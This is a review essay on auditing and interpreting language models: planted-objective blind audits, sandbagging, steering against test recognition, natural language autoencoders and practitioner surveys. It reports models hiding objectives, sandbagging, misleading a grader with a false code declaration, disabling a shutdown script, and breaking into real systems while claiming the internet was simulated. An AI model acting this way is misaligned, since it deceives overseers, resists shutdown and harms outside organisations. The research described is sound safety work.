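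Steering is more attractive when prompting is unsuitable. A company can strengthen, weaken or remove a steering vector without writing a new prompt. Users can't get rid of the vector by telling the model to ignore it, as they might with a system prompt, although AxBench leaves open how well steering resists deliberate attempts to get around it. Preventive steering changes what a model learns during fine-tuning, which a later prompt can't do. Safety researchers also steer models that show signs of recognising a test, because telling a model that the conversation is real may only make it more likely to treat it as a test.

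## Auditing a language model for behaviour nobody tested

Developers test a new language model for the faults they have thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. An audit should find what those tests miss, so nobody can tell the auditors what to look for. An audit's success is hard to measure because nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model, as others planted hospital tags in X-rays, and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

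### Blind tests with a planted fault

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where the grading is mistaken. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, but others were not, such as scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide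 this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Four teams and one model are too few to establish how much the SAEs contributed. The training data may have mattered more, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to it. An outside auditor would rarely have that access.

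*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind audit of ten models by a single team. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models. They caution that a method that works once people know which models are sandbagging might still have failed in the blind audit. They couldn't repeat the audit because the team then knew which models were sandbagging.

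### Agents with and without internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made the tests repeatable by replacing the human auditors with a language model. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions because they planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

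The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the model, used one extra tool, and finished with ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools used only the model's outputs, and each had a second language model write many varied prompts:

- *Text completion*, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
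- *User sampling*, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- *Prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

Five tools used activations: two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token scores) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). These tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

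SAE features clearly helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 with text completion, so the evidence was available without looking inside the model. On another model, which faked solutions to impossible programming problems, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

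The comparison was somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 stock prompts, while the best output-based tools wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. A stronger agent might also make better use of ambiguous features. Even so, anyone proposing an internal tool for audits now has to compare it with a language model that writes varied prompts, which is much harder to beat than plain chat.

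### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests

In an audit of a real model, nobody has planted a behaviour for the auditors to find. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did. The tests therefore couldn't show whether it would behave as well in a scenario it treated as real.

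Anthropic's researchers investigated this by steering the model, as described in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). They chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four of those ten had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on. The remaining four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

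| Test | Unsteered model called it a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

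In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that incriminated it, and the steered model deleted them after finishing its routine work. Steering by the same amount along ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions on the first test, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to make it misbehave. Anthropic could not rule out that the effective directions also represented ethical behaviour, or that steering had somewhat damaged the model's reasoning. It had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent.

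The transcripts showed that the model recognised tests. Steering added evidence that this recognition accounted for part of its good behaviour, and gave a rough estimate of how large a part. That estimate depends heavily on the choice of direction, since most directions on the first test gave 0% to 5%. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, but the transcripts alone would have been a good reason to build them.

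Anthropic continued this work in later system cards, trying activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (estimates of how features affect one another and the output) in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model's activations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

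### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It gives an auditor a few short paragraphs about one activation, whereas an SAE gives a list of features to interpret. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. The software inserts the activation $h$, taken from one layer at one token, where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes an explanation $z$. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing $h$, and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

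$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. Explanations that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward, and training makes similar ones more likely.

Reducing this error doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of short texts, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had imagined what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from this style. The explanations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% after full training. To check that the two models hadn't developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the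 explanations or translated them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse.

### Leads from Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one such transcript, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. They didn't need the NLA to notice the strange answers, but it led them to the cause, which they could then confirm from the data alone.

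In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Automated tests had already found this behaviour. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and attribution graphs supported that account.

The researchers also used the NLA to check whether the model recognised tests. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation described the situation as a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and all the flagged sessions were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested.

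Nobody can check these readings directly against what the model took the situation to be, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked that the readings moved as expected. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the readings, steering it away lowered them, and more realistic prompts tended to lower them. But in a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. A simple baseline would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model might notice new clues when asked, or answer dishonestly, but they report no comparison of the two methods.

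### The auditing benchmark and a harder test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the task from the 2025 blind test to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any of the training data, and NLAs also helped agents succeed more often when they could search all of it. SAEs trained on general text helped in neither case. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

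The result is encouraging, but it depends on how the researchers defined and measured success. An agent succeeded only if it showed that the model's behaviour came from its knowledge of reward-model errors, and the researchers had revised the grading to give more credit for evidence from activations. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of unwanted behaviours that agents found. They also worked only at some layers, since the output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the fake study, they found it almost at once and the NLA didn't help.

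Planted faults may also be easier to read from activations than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on mistakes that models make without special training. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of numbers returned by a function called with 10 and 2, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

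An agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve its predictions. This held for both models in the main test and for predictors from three model families. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA outputs contained a claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. This is strong evidence against using the tools to predict the effects of edits, especially as several of the researchers had helped to develop them. It doesn't rule out using them to suggest what to investigate. In practice, a developer would edit the prompt and run the model again, which the test did not allow.

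### Explanations with invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the explanations from four NLAs released by Anthropic against the text each model had been reading (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In an example from an NLA they trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

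The same explanations also contained a lot of correct information. A second language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. The measure of false claims can also overstate them, because it counts a correct statement about the model's processing as unsupported if the text doesn't mention what the statement describes. But while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of unsupported claims, Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs by Anthropic's method and found that such claims became more common as reconstruction improved. More training of the same kind therefore can't be expected to solve the problem.

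Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the difficulty to the training objective, which rewards an explanation for letting the reconstructor pick out the right activation. A false description can do that as well as a true one. If a verbaliser always wrote "a king of the Joseon dynasty" for text about Korean historical records, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase signalled even when the text mentioned no king. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is true. Explanations may still give useful leads, depending on how often those leads prove correct when checked independently.

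Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur at several tokens over claims that appear once. Both rules worked on average for claims about the text. Auditors most want to rely on claims about what a model suspects or intends, but nobody can test the rules on those claims in the same way.

A verbaliser may also merely guess the text around the activation. Researchers can partly test this with models that hint at a secret word but never say it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs made for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve fine-tuned versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the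 verbaliser the difference, which revealed the word for most of their models. The verbalisers evidently do more than copy the text, though a language model that read only the hints might also guess some of the words.

### What activations added after real incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called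 the internet a simulation, and Anthropic at first assumed that it believed this.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in a longer assessment, mainly because of experiments with the transcripts. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result by itself, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

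Activations gave weaker evidence. The model's written reasoning mentioned a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of those (19%) the NLA's explanations described the environment as real. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often an NLA calls a simulated environment real. The explanations also suggested rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model defended its actions as harmless. Anthropic points out that an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the answer was doing. It considers the findings from activations inconclusive on their own, and places more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions.

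Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. No earlier test had combined a security exercise, conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real, and the lack of a solution within the permitted targets. When Anthropic later tried its new monitors of written reasoning on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to misclassify the internet as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might avoid that mistake, but 19% of actions is a weak basis for an alarm.

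### How often internal tools found something new

No company has published how many leads its interpretability tools produced and how many proved correct, so their success rate in real audits is unknown. In the cases Anthropic has described, people or automated tests usually noticed the behaviour first, and the tools suggested a cause. The clearest finding that wasn't visible in the outputs is that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in seven evaluations without saying so. During training of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA produced explanations about misleading a grader after the model had used a forbidden macro and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but anyone who compared the code with the instructions could have caught the false declaration.

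Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the tools, trained the models and chose which cases to publish. Its staff also contributed to two studies with unfavourable results for internal tools, AuditBench and the test on natural mistakes, so the company hasn't published only successes. Outside researchers have tested NLAs on open models, but they can't examine Claude's activations. Anthropic has now identified four security incidents and has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate them with access to transcripts and staff.

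## Why practitioners remain sceptical, and the replies

Few developers take part in an audit like Anthropic's. Most build classifiers and text tools for banks, hospitals and software companies, and researchers have interviewed some of them about how they use interpretability. The main studies interviewed 15 to 22 people each, often recruited through personal contacts, so they are better evidence of why people use or avoid a method than of how many do.

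### What practitioners say about the tools

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to decide whether an imaginary company could release a classifier that names rooms for blind people. In the scenario, an intern had left behind the classifier, which was trained on photographs from web searches. Participants saw its test accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and some sample images. The researchers had chosen the images to hint at hidden faults. For instance, the training photographs looked like pages from a catalogue, whereas blind users would photograph ordinary homes.

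Participants brought up almost no explanation method other than saliency maps, and hardly any mentioned the debugging tools that researchers have published. They used the maps in four ways: to find objects that the model had wrongly learned to rely on, to judge from a map's general shape whether training had gone too far, to make a last check before release, and to reassure clients. Non-experts mentioned only the first use.

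Three quarters of the more experienced participants didn't mention looking for hidden faults until the interviewer raised the subject. Only three would have tested a suspicion directly, for example by masking part of an image and running the model again. The others would mostly have changed the data or the model and checked whether the results improved. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." This rule is risky because a classifier that relies on watermarks can score just as well if the test images also contain them.

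Some participants wanted tools that would summarise the objects in a group of misclassified images, or show whether a model had learned a known bad cue such as a pacemaker. Researchers designed SpRAy and TCAV for roughly these purposes, but Balayn and colleagues didn't test whether the participants would find them useful.

People who work with text use a similarly narrow set of methods. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities, all with at least two years' experience. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. The researchers had contacted 94 experts, and those who agreed were probably more interested in explanations than most, so even people who choose to use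 these tools are often dissatisfied.

Their complaints were mostly practical. Explanations took too long to compute, software libraries were poorly maintained, and the usual methods were not feasible for large language models. Results were worse in languages other than English. Some industry participants couldn't tell what the EU's AI Act required of them. Many also had no way to judge whether an explanation was good, which matters because their most common motive was to justify a model's output to users, clients or regulators. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, another interview study, also found that practitioners often used SHAP and LIME, had no standard approach, and struggled to communicate with non-technical people.

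That last difficulty is central to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* by Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020). They interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields from banking to healthcare, and found that interpretability often involves people in different roles comparing their ideas of what the model does. They call these roles model builders, breakers and consumers. Practitioners valued interpretability for building trust both in the model and between data scientists and their colleagues. An explanation can build trust without being faithful to the model, so commercial demand for explanations is weak evidence that they are accurate.

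Experience doesn't seem to remove the difficulties. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they shared nearly identical problems, including deciding what question to ask of a model and coordinating with teams that worked differently. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, the researchers described even self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular training during their ordinary work.

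### How the research influences other work

Orgad and colleagues report that Mosbach and colleagues (2024) examined how other papers cite interpretability research. Most citations are for its ideas and don't credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

Citation counts can miss practical uses, because a company that installs a probe may never publish a paper about it. They can also miss slow effects, as when the idea that feed-forward blocks act as memories led to methods for editing facts. But the pattern agrees with other evidence. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

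Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier results on a shared benchmark. Interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, so researchers can build on a method for years before anyone finds out whether it helps with a real task.

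### Simple methods often do the job

The best-supported objection is that simpler tools work as well or better. Prompting beat steering directions on AxBench, ordinary probes matched sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on most detection tasks, and varied prompts revealed more planted behaviours than tools that read activations did.

Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a commercial model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. According to Potts, people discovered the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals gave a warning or contributed to the repair. Potts defends interpretability against most criticisms, but says he would have been convinced that it can help with safety if it had played a meaningful role in this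 case.

The case shows that a company can diagnose and repair a serious fault without interpretability. It is less informative about faults that are hard to see, because anyone who reads the answers can notice flattery. Potts was also writing before Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. That experiment is a better example of internal tools adding evidence that ordinary tests couldn't provide.

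Even interpretability researchers sometimes find that they don't need to examine a model's internals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team describes giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and telling it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Examining activations in so large a model would have taken substantial resources, and the team stopped once the simpler method had worked.

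Defenders reply that simple methods usually depend on someone knowing what to look for. Google DeepMind's team concluded from its own work that SAEs are useful for discovering the unexpected, but that a researcher with a clear target does better to build a dataset. In a recent example, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours planted during fine-tuning. Their method needs the original model but no labelled examples of the behaviour.

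Potts accepts the objection for now. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as models are used in more adversarial situations. This division of effort is reasonable, but it implies that most of interpretability's benefit to safety is still to come.

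### Expertise and access to the weights

Using these methods requires understanding the model's internals and learning specialised software, which is one reason outsiders rarely adopt them. Orgad and colleagues also argue that a developer trying to fix a failure can do little with the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

Language models are starting to reduce the skill required. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, select neurons from automated descriptions and from the passages that activated them most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce explanations in ordinary English and have released their training code and trained versions for popular open models. But it takes experience to know which parts of a fluent explanation to doubt. Since a large share of the specific claims in such explanations are false, making the explanations easier to obtain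 could lead to more mistakes.

Lack of access is harder to solve with better software. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but these are usually proprietary, so outsiders can't examine their activations. The companies that build the models don't have this problem, which helps to explain why the clearest deployments and audits come from them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic product, or a regulator investigating a chatbot, would still need the developer to grant access or run the analysis.

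### Small models and artificial tasks

Many studies of language models' mechanisms examine how a small model predicts a single next token, while people use chatbots to write whole answers. Orgad and colleagues contrast this with the rest of machine learning, which moved from handwritten digits to large collections of photographs as it matured. They accept that small tasks are useful for controlled experiments but warn that the findings may not transfer.

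Some artificial tasks are useful because the researcher knows the answer. Nobody could have measured how often saliency maps reveal shortcuts without planting some. The problem arises when researchers treat success on such a task as evidence about real faults. Natural language autoencoders helped agents find a planted objective, but they did not improve predictions about mistakes that models make without special training.

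The objection is weaker than it was a few years ago. Researchers have tested probes on Gemini and Claude, used SAE features in an audit before a model's release, and developed methods for tracing mechanisms across inputs of different lengths. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises against exploratory work on toy models, very small language models or models with planted behaviours unless the work has a convincing link to a larger goal. That seems too strict for models with planted behaviours, which have provided some of the best evidence that popular tools don't work.

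### Checking an explanation

The practitioners in Dhaini and colleagues' study had no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation or compare methods. Some suggested adding human explanations to datasets so that developers could check whether a method highlights the words people consider important.

This would create a shared benchmark, but with the same limitation as radiologists' outlines for saliency maps. If a classifier detects hate speech partly from the name of a website, a faithful explanation should highlight the name, but it would score lower for disagreeing with the annotators.

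A better reply is to test an explanation's predictions. If it attributes a decision to one phrase, removing that phrase should change the decision. If it attributes strange behaviour to certain training examples, those examples should be in the training data, as they were for Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian.

An explanation of what a model intends is harder to test, because it may fit several patterns of behaviour equally well. Researchers can check whether different methods agree, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, but two methods that use the same activations can make the same mistake. The objection is therefore much weaker for claims about cues and training data than for claims about motives.

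### Whether larger models make it unnecessary

Some sceptics rely on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple systems given more scale eventually beat systems that people have customised with their own knowledge. On this view, any improvement from studying a model's mechanisms will soon be obsolete.

Potts replies that understanding a model can also show what has to change before it can scale. His example is positional encoding, which transformers use to keep track of word order. Early transformers used absolute encodings, which mark each token with its place in the text, such as 57th. Researchers studied the limitations of these encodings and what models had learned from them, then found schemes that work better at scale and helped make today's very long prompts possible. Potts says that scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough.

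The example counters the claim that studying models leads only to customised tricks. It gives weaker support to interpretability as a distinct field, because Potts counts any careful analysis of a network as interpretability "in a broad sense". Most engineers already do some of this analysis. A sceptic could accept the example and still doubt the value of SAEs or saliency maps.

Orgad and colleagues look instead at faults that have persisted or worsened as models have grown. They list invented facts, bias, the loss of old knowledge during new training, and vulnerability to small malicious changes in the input. Ordinary tests detect these faults without explaining them, so understanding the mechanism could suggest repairs or at least rule some out. But a fault's persistence doesn't show that interpretability is the best way to fix it. Better data or a different training method might fix the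 fault first, as happened with GPT-4o.

Orgad and colleagues also cite Agia and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to identify harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. This allowed them to achieve the best results so far with 33% of the original data.

### Google DeepMind's turn to chosen problems

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these criticisms. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then picks a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that should indicate progress on that problem.

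The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Afterwards the researchers couldn't say what level of error would be good enough, or what a small improvement meant for anyone using the features. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests. The team believes it would have reached its conclusions sooner if it had started with them.

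Researchers can end up optimising for a proxy task instead of the problem it stands for. The post describes a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the task might differ from the real problem, and to replace it if it stops representing that problem well. This depends on the researchers' judgement, and the history of deletion scores for saliency maps shows how easily researchers can keep optimising a measure after its flaws are known.

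Critics of the new approach also worry that researchers who choose projects for their expected impact may never make discoveries like those of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. The team says that this "might be true", and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it even without encouragement, because researchers enjoy it. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings make a difference.

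Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic and Google DeepMind's team both eventually test their findings on something outside the research itself, and they disagree mostly about how long to wait before doing so. Lindsey's team explores more freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check, and Google DeepMind's team praises the results. Google DeepMind's team also acknowledges that two weeks is short for research that requires training a new kind of model.

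### Curiosity and full understanding

Other researchers defend work with no immediate use. Orgad and colleagues want usefulness to be a central measure of success, but they cite Bau (2025) for the view that foundational research may eventually lead to practical results. They ask only that researchers explain how their findings could matter outside the field.

Potts also wants deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models. He answers the claim that nobody can understand such complex systems by arguing that neural networks are deterministic and built by people, so they should be easier to study than living organisms, which biologists still study. Unlike the company teams, he recommends that the field focus less on AI safety.

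Cammarata makes the most optimistic recent case for full understanding in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped establish the view that networks mix unrelated ideas within single neurons, and now thinks he and others misread the evidence. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

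Cammarata reports a similar change for language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. With better tools, preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main function and another 7% had two related functions, leaving only 2% to 4% unexplained. He thinks neurons often seem incoherent because they start responding to related ideas during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

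Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also works for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly, without first training an SAE. That would remove one obstacle to full understanding, but researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still be far from knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. The objection about simple baselines would also remain, because detectors built from individual neurons usually do worse than trained classifiers.

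### When written reasoning reveals less

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team mainly used to seek a full account of how networks work, built up from interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

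One reason for the change is that Anthropic has more incidents to explain, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know how the model interpreted the situation and what drove its decisions. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, but the evidence from activations was inconclusive when Anthropic investigated the July incidents.

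The other main reason concerns reading a model's written reasoning, the simple baseline for monitoring it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute described the same trend in December 2026 and said other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

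A monitor that reads activations can become more valuable in these conditions without getting any better. Suppose that reading the reasoning catches a share $r$ of harmful episodes, and that an internal monitor catches a share $m$ of those it misses. The internal monitor then adds

$$(1-r)\,m$$

to the share of episodes caught. If $r$ is 90% and $m$ is 20%, it adds two episodes in every hundred. If $r$ falls to 50% and $m$ stays the same, it adds ten. But the two methods together now catch only 60 episodes in a hundred instead of 92, so the internal monitor makes up for only a small part of the loss.

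This is the best current argument for investing in internal tools, but it only shows that they are needed. Better monitoring depends on raising $m$, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of it for serious misbehaviour by today's strongest models. To get one, a company would have to collect episodes that its text monitors missed, confirm by other means what had happened, and measure how many the internal monitor catches at an acceptable false positive rate.
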